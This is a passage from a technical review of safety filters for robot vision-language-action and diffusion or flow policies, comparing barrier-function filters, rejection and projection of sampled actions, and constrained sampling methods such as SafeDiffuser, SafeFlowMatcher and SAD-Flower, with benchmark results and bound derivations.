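Computing the barrier takes most of the time. On a grid of 1 cm cells over a cube 2.4 m wide, each update took 262 milliseconds. Wilkinson and colleagues instead use 3 cm cells for the whole space and 1 cm cells around the task, and accept a point as safe if it is free in either grid. This reduces the update time to 8.5 milliseconds.

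### The two filters on SafeLIBERO

Wilkinson and colleagues ran π0.5 alone, VLSA, VLPSA, and a version of VLPSA that ignores the held object, each for 1,600 episodes under the same protocol.

| | π0.5 alone | VLSA | VLPSA, held object ignored | VLPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 23.1% | 73.0% | 76.7% | 91.2% |
| Task success | 49.1% | 68.1% | 52.2% | 55.5% |
| Safe success | 18.3% | 54.4% | 38.0% | 52.1% |
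| Safe success, Spatial | 19.2% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 66.5% |
| Safe success, Goal | 20.0% | 76.8% | 44.5% | 53.2% |
| Safe success, Object | 20.8% | 55.0% | 25.2% | 38.2% |
| Safe success, Long | 13.2% | 26.0% | 27.8% | 50.2% |

VLSA collided in 27.0% of episodes and VLPSA in 8.8%. Their overall safe success rates did not differ significantly, however, because VLPSA more often left the task unfinished. It ended 39% of episodes with neither a collision nor a completed task, compared with 19% for VLSA and 5% for π0.5 alone. Which filter is preferable depends on whether a collision is worse than an unfinished task.

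In the Object suite, VLPSA lowered π0.5's task success from 49.5% to 39.0% but raised safe success from 20.8% to 38.2%. Nearly all the episodes it completed were free of collisions, whereas π0.5 alone collided in more than half of the episodes it completed. VLSA had higher task success (68.2%) and safe success (55.0%) than either, but it collided in 26.5% of episodes, compared with 5.8% for VLPSA. Wilkinson and colleagues describe failures in which the filter pushed the policy off its path, and the policy then tried to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. In other failures, the robot was already holding an object and needed a long detour, but the policy kept proposing short, unsafe moves.

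The 73.0% for VLSA is not a replication of either figure Hu and colleagues reported, because the protocols differ. Wilkinson and colleagues ran every controller at 100 commands per second instead of 20, identified the obstacle from the simulator's own labels instead of with a vision-language model, and slightly changed the criteria for success. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, stayed closer to the original, running the public VLSA code with a different vision-language model. In that test, VLSA avoided collisions in 69.3% of 1,600 episodes, close to the original 68.9%.

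The protocols also count collisions differently. The original test records a collision when the obstacle moves by more than 1 mm. Wilkinson and colleagues use contacts instead, but the simulator computes these from simplified shapes that can extend beyond the visible object, so they discard contacts in which the visible shapes never met. This check kept 89% of the recorded collisions by π0.5 alone, but only 41% of those by VLPSA. Discarding the rest could have made VLPSA look safer than it was, but the statistically clear differences between methods were the same under the 1 mm rule.

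### Why a filter with a proof still collided

VLPSA's theorem covers the whole arm and the held object, yet the robot still collided in about one episode in eleven. Wilkinson and colleagues give three reasons, including that some obstacles were never in a camera's view and that some held objects slipped in the gripper. The unseen obstacles were missing from the map even though the simulated sensors had no noise, and the slipped objects left the volume that the sample points covered.

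The third reason is that the simulator computes contact using simplified shapes, which can stick out past the visible objects. The filter keeps the arm away from only the visible object, so the arm can still touch the part that sticks out. The contact forces then push the arm off its commanded velocity. The proof assumes that the arm follows this velocity closely, and when it doesn't, the arm can drift into the visible object. The simplified shapes exist only in simulation, but a real arm that brushes against something missing from its map would break the same assumption.

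Wilkinson and colleagues also ran VLPSA on a real arm, with a version of π0.5 that they had fine-tuned on 430 obstacle-free demonstrations. The task was to put a banana in a bowl. In a cluttered scene, the policy alone completed the task but hit several objects, while the filtered policy completed it without hitting any. In another trial, the filtered robot completed the task twice while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. These trials illustrate the filter's behavior but don't provide success or collision rates. The plots show h staying positive throughout, but the software computes h from its own map, so it would also stay positive if the arm hit something missing from the map.

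### What a geometric guarantee assumes

Agarwal measured how much protection remains when some of a proof's assumptions fail. The tested filter extends VLSA from one ellipsoid on the end effector to five on the gripper, wrist and forearm, and tracks the obstacle's motion. Together with the VLPSA results, these tests suggest six assumptions that a designer needs to check.

- Every obstacle lies inside the region that the filter avoids. If part of an obstacle sticks out or is missing from the map, the filter will let the arm hit it. In Agarwal's tests with static obstacles, a filter with its ellipsoid 25 mm out of place kept 92% of its reduction in collisions, and one that was 50 mm out kept 73%. The fitted centre was typically 21 mm off.
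- The filter covers every part of the robot that can collide. Unguarded parts can hit things even while the barrier condition holds. Guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the end effector reduced collisions from 31.3% to 25.2% of static episodes.
- The arm follows the filtered command. If it doesn't, a safe command can still produce an unsafe motion. Agarwal's filter commands the gripper, and several joint motions can produce the same gripper motion, so the filter can only predict how the forearm will move.
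- The map and the commands are up to date. If they are not, the filter steers around a place the obstacle has left. Agarwal's filter caused similar numbers of collisions whether it located a moving obstacle at every control step or once a second, between 23% and 25% of episodes. At once every four seconds the figure was 30%, the same as with no tracking at all.
- Obstacles move slowly enough for the arm to avoid them. An object moving at 1 m/s travels 2.5 cm between updates of VLPSA's map, which it refreshes 40 times a second on the real robot. Even with a perfect map, an object can approach faster than the arm is able to retreat, and then no available command satisfies the barrier condition.
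- The robot starts in the safe set. An object lying on a table is already in contact when the gripper picks it up, so it starts outside. The barrier condition then drives it towards the safe set, but does not guarantee that it stays clear of obstacles on the way.

The quadratic program can also have no solution, and designers handle this case in different ways. Agarwal's filter executes the policy's action unchanged, which leaves the robot unprotected at that moment. Partly for this reason, Agarwal presents the reduction in collisions as an empirical result, not a guarantee.

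### Obstacles that move

VLSA fits its ellipsoid once, at the start of an episode. To follow a moving obstacle, Agarwal's filter tracks a patch of pixels on it and shifts the ellipsoid to match. This takes about 3 milliseconds per update on a laptop processor, whereas detecting the object again takes about 460. In simulated tests with one stationary and five moving conditions, the filter reduced collisions from 65.6% of episodes to 27.3% and raised safe success from 29.4% to 50.4%. In the same tests, VLSA had a collision rate of 35.7% and a safe success rate of 44.9%, though the difference in safe success between the two filters was not statistically significant. On a small real arm, the robot touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it.

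A filter that tracks objects must still know which ones are obstacles, and this can change during a task. A bowl is a target while the robot reaches for it, but an obstacle while the robot fetches something else. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reads the current target from inside the policy. VLA models contain attention heads, components that weight different parts of the image when the model computes an action. The paper reports that one head in π0.5 reliably gives most weight to the object the arm is heading for. At every control step, the filter adds up this weight for each tracked object, divides by the object's area in the image, and exempts the object with the highest score from avoidance. If no object is clearly ahead, it treats all of them as obstacles. Reading the head takes 0.8 milliseconds.

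The attention-guided filter was tested on a version of SafeLIBERO in which obstacles move for 1.5 seconds and then stop. Averaged over the four suites, π0.5 alone collided in 76% of episodes. A filter that located the obstacle only at the start still collided in 71%, even though it had the simulator's true labels. The attention-guided filter collided in 27%, and its safe success rate was 56%, compared with 26% for the filter that did not update. With static obstacles, the attention-guided filter collided more often than the other filter, in 27% of episodes compared with 21%.

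This approach makes the filter depend on the policy it is meant to check. If the policy steers the gripper toward the wrong object, the filter may exempt that object and allow the collision. Park and colleagues also found that attention to the correct target tended to be weaker early in episodes that later failed. The exemption may therefore be least reliable when the policy is making mistakes. Their filter guards only the end effector, and they describe its barrier as a practical margin rather than a formal certificate. When its quadratic program has no solution, the filter stops the robot.

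### Filtering a whole chunk at once

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark of 75 tasks, which include avoiding clutter, working near human hands and refusing dangerous instructions. It includes 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. After training on all of them, π0.5 still collided in 10% of trials on tasks with unfamiliar hand poses and objects, compared with 12.7% after training on a tenth of them.

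For real robots, Cui and colleagues add a filter that corrects the whole action chunk together. They argue that correcting each action separately makes the arm jitter. Their filter looks for a sequence of actions that stays close to the policy's, changes little from one action to the next, and satisfies

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)h(current state) − ξ

at every step. This is the barrier condition for sampled time, softened by a slack ξ that carries a penalty, so the guarantee does not hold for any chunk in which ξ is above zero.

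Wilkinson and colleagues object that a filter acting only on whole chunks is slow to respond to obstacles entering the workspace. Their own filter checks the arm 150 times a second while it tracks the chunk's path. Cui and colleagues report one real-world test of their filter, in which π0 had to move a bowl to a plate with a fragile bottle in the way. The arm knocked the bottle over without the filter and went around it with the filter on.

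## What a filter does to the distribution of sampled actions

Because a generative policy draws its nominal actions at random, a filter changes how often the robot takes each action. Two filters can satisfy the same constraint but produce very different behaviour. For example, rejection redraws until a sample is safe, while projection moves an unsafe sample to the nearest safe action.

### Rejection

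For one query to the policy, let p be the probability density of its actions, C the set of safe actions, and Z the probability that a draw is safe. Rejection returns actions with density

q(a) = p(a)/Z for a in C, and q(a) = 0 otherwise

Rejection sampling redraws from the policy until an action is safe, which gives the policy's distribution conditioned on safety. Conditioning divides every safe action's density by Z, the probability that a sampled action is safe, so a safe action that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. Rejection needs 1/Z draws on average.

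Total variation distance, a standard measure of how far q is from p, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Here the difference is largest for the event that the action is unsafe, because q is lower than p exactly on the unsafe actions. The policy's distribution p gives this event probability 1 − Z, and the distribution after rejection, q, gives it zero, so the distance is 1 − Z.

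The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(q/p) over actions drawn from q. Under rejection this ratio is 1/Z for every action, so

KL(q‖p) = −log Z

No other distribution on the safe set is closer to the policy in KL divergence. To see this, take any density r that is zero outside C. On C, p equals Zq, so

KL(r‖p) = average of log(r/(Zq)) under r = KL(r‖q) − log Z

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the smallest possible value is −log Z, and only r = q reaches it. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives this proof for text that must satisfy a constraint. *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* (Blanke, Shamekh and colleagues, 2025) states the same result for continuous generative models. The order of the distributions matters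 because KL(p‖q) is infinite for any filter that removes actions the policy can produce.

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) gives an idea of how often draws are unsafe in practice. Its filter ran each chunk from π0.5 in the simulator, then restored the simulator's state and decided whether to execute the chunk. It departed from the policy's chunk at 3.6% of decisions on LIBERO's Spatial suite and 4.9% on LIBERO-10. At four decisions per second, this is about one departure every seven seconds on Spatial and every five on LIBERO-10. Even with averages this low, most draws can be unsafe at a few decisions.

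### Projection

Projection leaves safe draws unchanged and moves every unsafe draw to the boundary of the safe set. With the gripper 0.10 m from a wall and a gain of 2, every commanded speed above 0.2 m/s becomes 0.2 m/s. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing, because many unsafe actions become the same safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) describes the resulting density as "Dirac-like", meaning that a positive share of the probability lies on a boundary that has no volume.

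Aliasing can affect a large part of the action range. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a failed training run in which a barrier filter mapped 55% of the range to a single action. The learned value was almost the same for every action in the range, so it gave the training algorithm almost no basis for distinguishing good actions from bad ones.

A continuous policy gives the boundary zero probability, whereas projection gives it probability 1 − Z, the policy's chance of an unsafe draw. If that chance is above zero, the ratio of the two probabilities is infinite, and so is the KL divergence. The total variation distance is 1 − Z for both operations, so it does not distinguish them. This is the smallest distance possible for any filter that removes all unsafe actions.

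### Two routes round an obstacle

Suppose a policy chooses the lateral position at which a robot passes an obstacle. Its distribution is a mixture of two normal distributions, centred at −0.30 m with weight 0.7 and at +0.30 m with weight 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. The obstacle extends from −0.45 m to +0.05 m.

| Position | Policy alone | Rejection | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
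| Left of the obstacle | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Exactly −0.45 m | 0% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Inside the obstacle | 69.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Exactly +0.05 m | 0% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Right of the obstacle | 30.0% | 99.7% | 30.0% |

About 30% of draws are safe, nearly all of them from the right-hand mode. Rejection sampling therefore needs 3.3 draws on average and almost always sends the robot to the right. The distribution of accepted actions has a total variation distance of 0.70 and a KL divergence of 1.2 nats from the policy's distribution.

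Projection puts the robot at exactly −0.45 m in 68% of cases. This position is three standard deviations from the centre of the left-hand mode, so the policy's density there is about 1% of that mode's peak. It also leaves no clearance between the robot and the obstacle. Draws to the right of −0.20 m are closer to the obstacle's other edge, so projection moves them to +0.05 m. As a result, two draws a millimetre apart on either side of −0.20 m end up half a metre apart.

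The KL divergence of projection is infinite partly because positions are assumed to be infinitely precise. If positions are rounded to the nearest millimetre, the divergence is about 6.6 nats, and at a tenth of a millimetre it is 8.2. An infinite divergence also doesn't mean that an action is bad. A filter that always chose +0.30 m, the centre of a mode, would have infinite divergence too, because it removes the policy's randomness. The policy's density at an action is more useful for judging that action.

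Projection is better than rejection on another measure, the distance between the original action and the filtered one. It moves the position by 0.10 m on average, while turning the policy's distribution into the one rejection produces means moving probability by an average of 0.42 m. If the robot has already started round the left side, a sudden switch to the right could be worse than a small correction.

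The advantage of rejection also depends on the second mode. If the policy had only the left-hand mode, rejection would need 741 draws on average. At the 0.1 seconds per sample that Chi and colleagues reported, drawing them one at a time would take more than a minute. The accepted position would be, on average, only 1.4 cm beyond the edge that projection finds immediately. Pan and colleagues found only one cluster of samples even in situations chosen for their ambiguity, so having a single mode may be common. *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) combines the two operations to avoid both the long wait and the unlikely actions.

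### Safe chunks and safe episodes

For a single query, rejecting unsafe samples gives the safe distribution closest to the policy's. If a filter does this separately for each chunk, however, the resulting episodes do not follow the policy's distribution conditioned on the whole episode being safe. Rejecting chunks separately does not account for the possibility that a safe chunk leads to a state with few or no safe continuations.

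Suppose a robot can enter one of two corridors, and the first chunk is safe either way. The policy enters the left corridor with probability 0.7 and the right with probability 0.3. In the left corridor only 1 in 100 of its next chunks is safe, while in the right corridor all of them are. A filter that checks each chunk separately accepts the first draw, so it sends the robot left in 70% of episodes and then needs 100 draws on average to find a safe next chunk. Without the filter, the robot goes left and stays safe with probability 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, and goes right and stays safe with probability 0.3. Conditioning on the whole episode being safe therefore sends the robot left only 2.3% of the time. If the left corridor had no safe continuation, this figure would be zero, but with the chunk-level filter the robot would still get stuck in 70% of episodes.

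In general, let S(x) be the probability that the unfiltered policy stays safe from state x until the episode ends. If a safe chunk a takes the robot from x to x′, the two approaches draw it with these densities:

chunk by chunk: p(a)/Z

whole episode: p(a) S(x′)/S(x)

They agree only if S(x′) is the same after every safe chunk the policy might draw. *EigenSafe* (2025) gives a recursion for S. The probability of staying safe for t + 1 steps is the average, over the policy's draws, of the probability of staying safe for t steps from the next state, with unsafe states counted as zero.

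The same problem arises when a language model writes text one word at a time. Kim, Thonet and colleagues give the example of a model that must not write "malaria". If a filter blocks only that word, the model can still begin a sentence about mosquitoes and the risk of disease, and then has to end it unnaturally. Conditioning on the whole text not containing the word would make such openings less likely. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that, for text generators, filtering word by word and conditioning on the whole text can produce different distributions.

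One remedy is to accept an action only if a safe plan can follow it, as Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive filter does. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) looks for such a plan by sampling many command sequences. It proves safety at all later times using the same kind of stored backup plan and terminal safe set. It samples from several clusters of sequences because a single normal distribution can miss a safe region separate from the others.

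*Certify, Then Select* (2026) proves a similar result for chunks from an unmodified diffusion policy. If predictions are exact, the constraint doesn't change, and the robot starts with a safe backup that brings it to rest, then the robot always has either a certified chunk or the backup to execute. The proof does not depend on how the filter selects among the certified chunks, so a designer can use whichever selection rule is best for the task.

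These guarantees cover safety but not task completion. In the corridor example, a filter with a stopping backup would let the robot enter the left corridor and might then have to stop it there. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) addresses this for VLA models by weighting each chunk according to the continuations that stay safe and complete the task. Computing these weights exactly is generally impractical while the robot is running, so the method uses an approximate score to compare a few candidates.

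In a simulator, a simple way to sample from the conditioned distribution is to run whole episodes and keep the safe ones. In the original SafeLIBERO test, π0.5 alone avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes, so this would take about six runs for each safe one. This method is not an option on a real robot because the discarded episodes would include real collisions. Both calculations also assume that the policy's distribution stays fixed, but interventions can shift a VLA model away from the behaviour in its demonstrations (*Intervention-Robust VLA*, 2026).

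### A predictive filter for several modes

In the two-route example, a predictive filter that starts from one nominal action would try to stay near the left-hand mode whenever the policy drew from it. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, instead give the filter all the modes at once. Each mode m is a candidate trajectory with a weight and a spread, and together they form a mixture of normal distributions. The filter chooses the trajectory x that

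minimises −log Σₘ wₘ exp(−½ dₘ(x)), subject to the robot's dynamics and all constraints

Here dₘ(x) is the squared distance from x to mode m, scaled by the mode's spread, and wₘ is the mode's weight divided by a constant that depends on its spread. The formula is called a log-sum-exp objective. Close to one mode, that mode's term dominates the sum, and the filter behaves like an ordinary filter that tracks a single trajectory. If an obstacle blocks the mode, the safe trajectories near it have low density, and a trajectory near another mode can score better.

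In the two-route example, the policy's density at +0.30 m is about 39 times its density at −0.45 m, so the filter would choose +0.30 m. It would stay on the left only if a correction of less than about 6.5 cm cleared the obstacle there. Unlike rejection, the filter always returns the same position.

Jun and Joa prove a mode-selection theorem that gives a lower bound on the mixture density at the filter's optimum. The bound is the largest product, across modes, of a mode's weight and its density at the safe trajectory closest to it. It holds because the mixture density is a sum of non-negative terms and so is at least as large as each term at any trajectory.

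The theorem applies to the global optimum, but the solver finds only local ones. In the two-route example, −0.45 m is a local optimum because moving further left lowers the density and moving right hits the obstacle. A solver that starts on the left could stop there and miss the right-hand route. The theorem is also only about the density of the chosen trajectory, and a likely trajectory may not complete the task.

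Jun and Joa tested the filter on a simulated car that had to park at any of four goals within 50 seconds without a collision. The modes came from four separate policies, each trained by reinforcement learning for one goal, rather than from a diffusion policy. A fixed formula set the modes' weights from the car's heading and its distance to each goal. Half of the 100 scenarios had a wall that blocked the modes with the highest initial weights. The single-mode filter tracked only the mode with the highest weight. The parallel filter corrected each mode separately and executed the result with the highest return over the planning horizon.

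| Successes in 50 scenarios | Wall, 1 s horizon | Wall, 2 s horizon | Open, 1 s horizon | Open, 2 s horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-mode filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Parallel filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Multimodal filter | 48 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

The multimodal filter succeeded in 98 of 100 scenarios with the shorter horizon and 99 with the longer one. None of the filters caused a collision, so every failure was a car not reaching a goal in time. With the wall in place, the single-mode filter failed in all 50 scenarios at both horizons because it could not switch to the other side. In the open layout with the longer horizon, the single-mode filter succeeded every time, one more success than the multimodal filter had. With four modes and the longer horizon, the multimodal filter took about 80 milliseconds per step, within the car's control step of 100 milliseconds. The parallel filter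 took 237 milliseconds with the wall and 351 without it.

The test favors a filter that changes modes, because reaching any of the four goals counted as a success. A robot told to put a cup on a particular shelf may have fewer alternatives. The filter also has no terminal safe set, so it is not guaranteed to find a plan at the next step, and the absence of collisions is an empirical result.

A diffusion or flow policy doesn't output a list of modes with weights and spreads, so a designer using the method with one would have to estimate these from samples. In 44% of queries, sixteen independent samples would miss a mode with a weight of 5%.

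### The bound on lost return

Jun and Joa also state a limit on how much a filter can reduce performance. They measure performance by the expected return J, the sum of future rewards with each step's reward discounted by a factor γ slightly below one. Their bound is

J(filtered) ≥ J(policy) − √2 γ ε √δ / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the largest KL divergence between the filtered and unfiltered policies in any state, and ε is the largest advantage, meaning the most that one action can raise or lower the expected return relative to the policy's average in that state.

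The bound limits the loss only if δ is finite, but this filter returns a single trajectory in each state. A single output has infinite KL divergence from a continuous policy, so the bound allows any loss. The same infinity appears in the derivation of the objective, where Jun and Joa model the output as a normal distribution whose width shrinks to zero. As the width shrinks, one term in the KL divergence grows without limit. That term is the same for every trajectory, so it does not affect which one the filter chooses, but it is still part of δ.

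A filter that keeps some randomness, such as rejection, can have a finite δ, but the bound of Jun and Joa is still loose when γ is close to one. By an identity in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), the change in return equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage of the filtered actions, taken over the states that the filtered policy visits. No advantage is larger than ε in magnitude, so no filter can lose more than ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε for γ = 0.99. If δ is 1.2 nats, as for rejection in the two-route example, the bound of Jun and Joa allows a loss of about 15,000ε. It improves on 100ε only if δ is below about 0.00005, which for rejection means fewer than about one unsafe draw in 20,000, even in the worst state.

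The same identity gives a tighter bound. In every state, the average advantage of the policy's own actions is zero, so a filter can lower it by at most 2ε times the total variation distance. For rejection, that distance is the probability of an unsafe draw, so

lost return ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ) × average probability of an unsafe draw

The average is again over the states that the filtered policy visits. With unsafe draws at 3.6% of decisions and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 7.2ε. This bound is still not very informative if one bad chunk can turn success into failure, because ε is then as large as the value of the whole task. The bound is the same for projection, which has the same total variation distance from the policy, so a designer cannot use it to choose between the two.

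The parking returns are not a test of either bound. The unfiltered policies had an average return of 528, compared with 366 for the multimodal filter with the wall and the longer horizon. Jun and Joa measured the unfiltered return in a car park without obstacles, so part of the difference comes from having to drive around obstacles. They also give no values for γ or δ.

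## Enforcing constraints during sampling

Rejection and projection act on finished actions, but other methods apply the constraint while the policy is still generating the action chunk. Researchers developed most of these methods for planners, which sample a path as a list of future states (waypoints) and leave a lower-level controller to follow it. They also work on action chunks if the designer can express the constraint in terms of the values the policy samples.

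### Gradient guidance

The simplest approach, gradient guidance, turns the constraint into a cost or reward and pushes the sample in the better direction at every denoising step. Mizuta and Leung (2024), in *CoBL-Diffusion*, used it to plan for robots moving among pedestrians. An ordinary denoising step draws the next sample from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. A guided step keeps the covariance but moves the mean to

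μ + Σg

where g is the gradient of the reward. Mizuta and Leung base the reward partly on the barrier condition, and run the sampled commands through a model of the robot to find the states they would produce.

Early in sampling, the sample is mostly noise, so its cost says little about the final action. A common remedy is to evaluate the cost on the network's running estimate of the clean action. For a flow policy this estimate is

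Â = X + (1 − τ) v(X, τ, O)

which is where the sample would end up if it kept its current velocity. Because the network learned by squared error, Â is roughly the average of all the clean actions that could have led to X. If these include a left and a right route, their average can run straight through the obstacle.

Suppose a policy passes an obstacle 0.30 m to the left or right of its centre, equally often, and the obstacle extends 0.10 m to each side. Every finished sample is safe. If the starting noise has a standard deviation of 0.30 m, the first estimate of the finished sample is always at the obstacle's centre. The estimate is still inside the obstacle for 82% of samples a fifth of the way through sampling, and for 17% halfway through. Guidance therefore pushes many samples that need no correction. At the exact centre, the left and right pushes cancel, so guidance gives no direction.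 Guidance can also fail to correct unsafe samples, because the average of two unsafe routes can be safe.

Guidance also does not guarantee that the finished sample satisfies the constraints. The size of the push depends on a weight that the designer chooses, and later steps can undo the push. The push is also proportional to Σ, which shrinks as the noise falls, so the push is weakest at the end, when the estimate is most accurate.

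*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested guidance on a diffusion planner in a maze with two added obstacles. It scored each constraint with a function that is zero at the obstacle's edge and −1 at its centre. The planner alone scored −0.98 and −0.89, so its paths went almost through the middle of both obstacles. With guidance, the scores were −0.79 and −0.98, slightly better for one obstacle and worse for the other. The average task score fell from 1.02 to 0.50.

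### SafeDiffuser: a barrier along denoising time

SafeDiffuser replaces the push with a hard condition. At each denoising step, the network proposes a less noisy path as usual. The software divides the proposed change by the step length, which gives each waypoint xₖ a velocity wₖ. A quadratic program then finds the velocities u that

minimise ‖u − w‖², subject to ∇b(xₖ)·uₖ + αb(xₖ) ≥ 0 for every waypoint k

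where b is the barrier function and α a positive gain. The software moves the path by u for one step and returns it to the network. This is the barrier condition from earlier, but time now counts denoising steps, and the moving object is the sample rather than the robot. The sample follows u exactly, so the program needs no model of the robot and no motor limits.

A robot under an ordinary barrier filter starts in the safe set, but the noisy path at the start of sampling is usually outside it. The condition forces b to rise at an unsafe waypoint, but the violation only shrinks exponentially, so the waypoint approaches the boundary without reaching it. Xiao and colleagues complete their proof using the random noise in each denoising step. If each step near the boundary has probability p of moving the waypoint inside, the chance that this happens within j steps is 1 − (1 − p)^j, which is 88%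 for p = 0.1 and twenty steps. They conclude that the finished path is safe with "almost probability 1", given enough steps. However, the noise shrinks towards the end of sampling, which can lower p. A flow policy adds no noise during sampling, so this part of the proof doesn't apply to it.

The hard condition can also trap waypoints. Once a waypoint is in the safe set it cannot leave, even if it entered on the wrong side of an obstacle. The network's velocity would move it through the obstacle towards its neighbours, so the quadratic program cancels that velocity. The finished path then has a waypoint stuck at the boundary, with a large jump on either side.

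Xiao and colleagues propose two variants that let waypoints cross obstacles early in denoising. The relaxed variant adds slack to the condition and reduces the slack's weight to zero by the end of normal denoising. It then runs extra steps under the hard condition, and its theorem holds only if there are enough of them. The time-varying variant replaces b ≥ 0 with b ≥ γ, where γ starts at or below the waypoint's initial value of b and rises to zero. Every waypoint then satisfies the condition from the start, so this variant's theorem does not depend on a waypoint meeting it through a chance jump. The theorem does assume denoising steps small enough for a continuous-time argument to hold.

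In the maze, all three versions of SafeDiffuser satisfied both constraints apart from tiny numerical errors. Their average scores were between 0.76 and 0.81, compared with 1.02 for the unfiltered planner. A much simpler method, which moves waypoints out of the obstacle, scored 0.75 and satisfied the simpler constraint but not the more complex one. SafeDiffuser took about 0.106 seconds per denoising step, compared with 0.007 without the filter. With 256 steps and 50 extra ones, a single path takes about half a minute. In a simulated block-stacking task with joint limits, the filter raised the average reward from 0.65 to 0.93. Xiao and colleagues suggest this may be because respecting the limits prevented collisions.

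### SafeFlowMatcher: predict, then correct

Yang, Jang and Han (2026) argue in *SafeFlowMatcher* against constraining half-finished samples, because the robot never executes them and repeated corrections distort the path. Their sampler first predicts a complete path without constraints, usually in a single flow step. It then moves this path with the velocity α(1 − t)v plus a safety correction, as t runs from 0 to 1. The factor 1 − t gradually reduces the network's contribution, v, so that the path settles.

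A small quadratic program for each waypoint chooses the velocity u closest to the network's that satisfies

∇b·u ≥ −ε sgn(b − δ)|b − δ|^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1

Here δ is a safety margin and ε sets the strength of the correction. With ρ = 1 this would be the ordinary condition, under which an unsafe waypoint never quite reaches the boundary. A power below 1 demands more speed close to the boundary, so the waypoint arrives within a time of at most

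(δ − b)^(1−ρ) / (ε(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.5 and ε = 1, a waypoint 0.04 below the margin reaches it within 0.4 units of time, or two-fifths of the correction phase. In mazes, Yang and colleagues also add slack at the beginning to avoid traps, and they measure this time from when the slack ends. The designer must choose ε and ρ so that every waypoint reaches the margin before t = 1. The theorem also assumes that the condition holds at every moment, but the software applies it in finite steps.

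Starting from a predicted path makes the initial violations smaller, so the corrections can be gentler. Yang and colleagues report faster, smoother and safer paths than SafeDiffuser and similar planners produce in mazes, locomotion and block stacking. With one or two constraints per waypoint, each quadratic program has an explicit solution, which reduces computing time. Using fewer correction steps reduces it further.

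### SAD-Flower: paths that the robot can follow

A path can avoid every obstacle and still be impossible for the robot to follow. Huang, Lederer and colleagues (2025), in *SAD-Flower*, therefore sample states s and actions a together and impose three requirements. States must be safe, actions must stay within the motors' limits, and each state must follow from the previous state and action according to a dynamics model f. The total mismatch with the model is

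V = ½ Σₖ ‖s(k) − f(s(k−1), a(k−1))‖²

Huang and colleagues add a virtual control input u to the flow, so that the sample moves with velocity v + u. The input is virtual because it acts on the sample, not on the motors. It stays at zero until a chosen time T₀. After that, a quadratic program finds the smallest u that satisfies

ḣ ≥ −φ(t)h for every state and action, and V̇ ≤ −φ(t)V, with φ(t) = c/(1 − t)²

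Each h is the signed distance to the edge of a constraint. Because φ grows without limit as t approaches 1, any remaining violation or mismatch shrinks to zero by the end of sampling, however large it was at T₀.

The theorem assumes that the quadratic program has a solution at every moment from T₀ onwards. Huang and colleagues prove that the conditions on states and actions can always be satisfied together if the distance functions are differentiable. The mismatch condition links states to actions, which could make the full program infeasible, but this never happened in their experiments.

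The table compares the method with a flow-matching planner and SafeDiffuser, using average results for a maze and for a one-legged hopping robot under a height limit. On the first three measures, a perfect score is zero.

| | Flow matching alone | SafeDiffuser | SAD-Flower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: state violation | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Maze: action violation | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Maze: model mismatch | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
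| Maze: reward | 1.43 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| Hopper: state violation | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Hopper: action violation | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Hopper: model mismatch | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Hopper: reward | 1.02 | 0.53 | 0.93 |

In tests by Huang and colleagues, SafeDiffuser broke the hopper's height limit, although Xiao and colleagues had found no meaningful violation on the same type of robot. SAD-Flower stayed within every limit, but how much reward it loses depends on how far the constraint conflicts with the task. When Huang and colleagues lowered the height limit from 1.6 to 1.4, the hopper's reward fell from 0.93 to 0.26.

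Each SAD-Flower sampling step took 0.06 seconds, compared with 0.01 without the quadratic program. DPCC, an earlier method that solves a non-convex optimisation problem at each step, took 4.24 seconds per step. SAD-Flower needs about 100 steps to make the mismatch negligible, so one plan can take up to six seconds. Huang and colleagues describe it as a method for planning rather than real-time control.

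The guarantee also depends on the dynamics model. Suppose the model is wrong by at most ζ per step, and a difference between two states grows by at most a factor L per step. After k steps, the real state can differ from the planned one by up to

ζ(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

With an error of 1 mm per step and L = 1.1, the accumulated error is 16 mm after ten steps and 57 mm after twenty. A designer can add this error as a safety margin, but the margin becomes large for long plans. In practice, the hopper stayed within its limits with a model trained on 1% of the data, but violations appeared at 0.1%.

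### Constricting barrier functions: a tube that tightens

Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, start with a safe set large enough to contain the initial noise and shrink it as the noise falls, much like the time-varying version of SafeDiffuser. Their barrier function is

h̃(x, t) = h(x) + ε(t)

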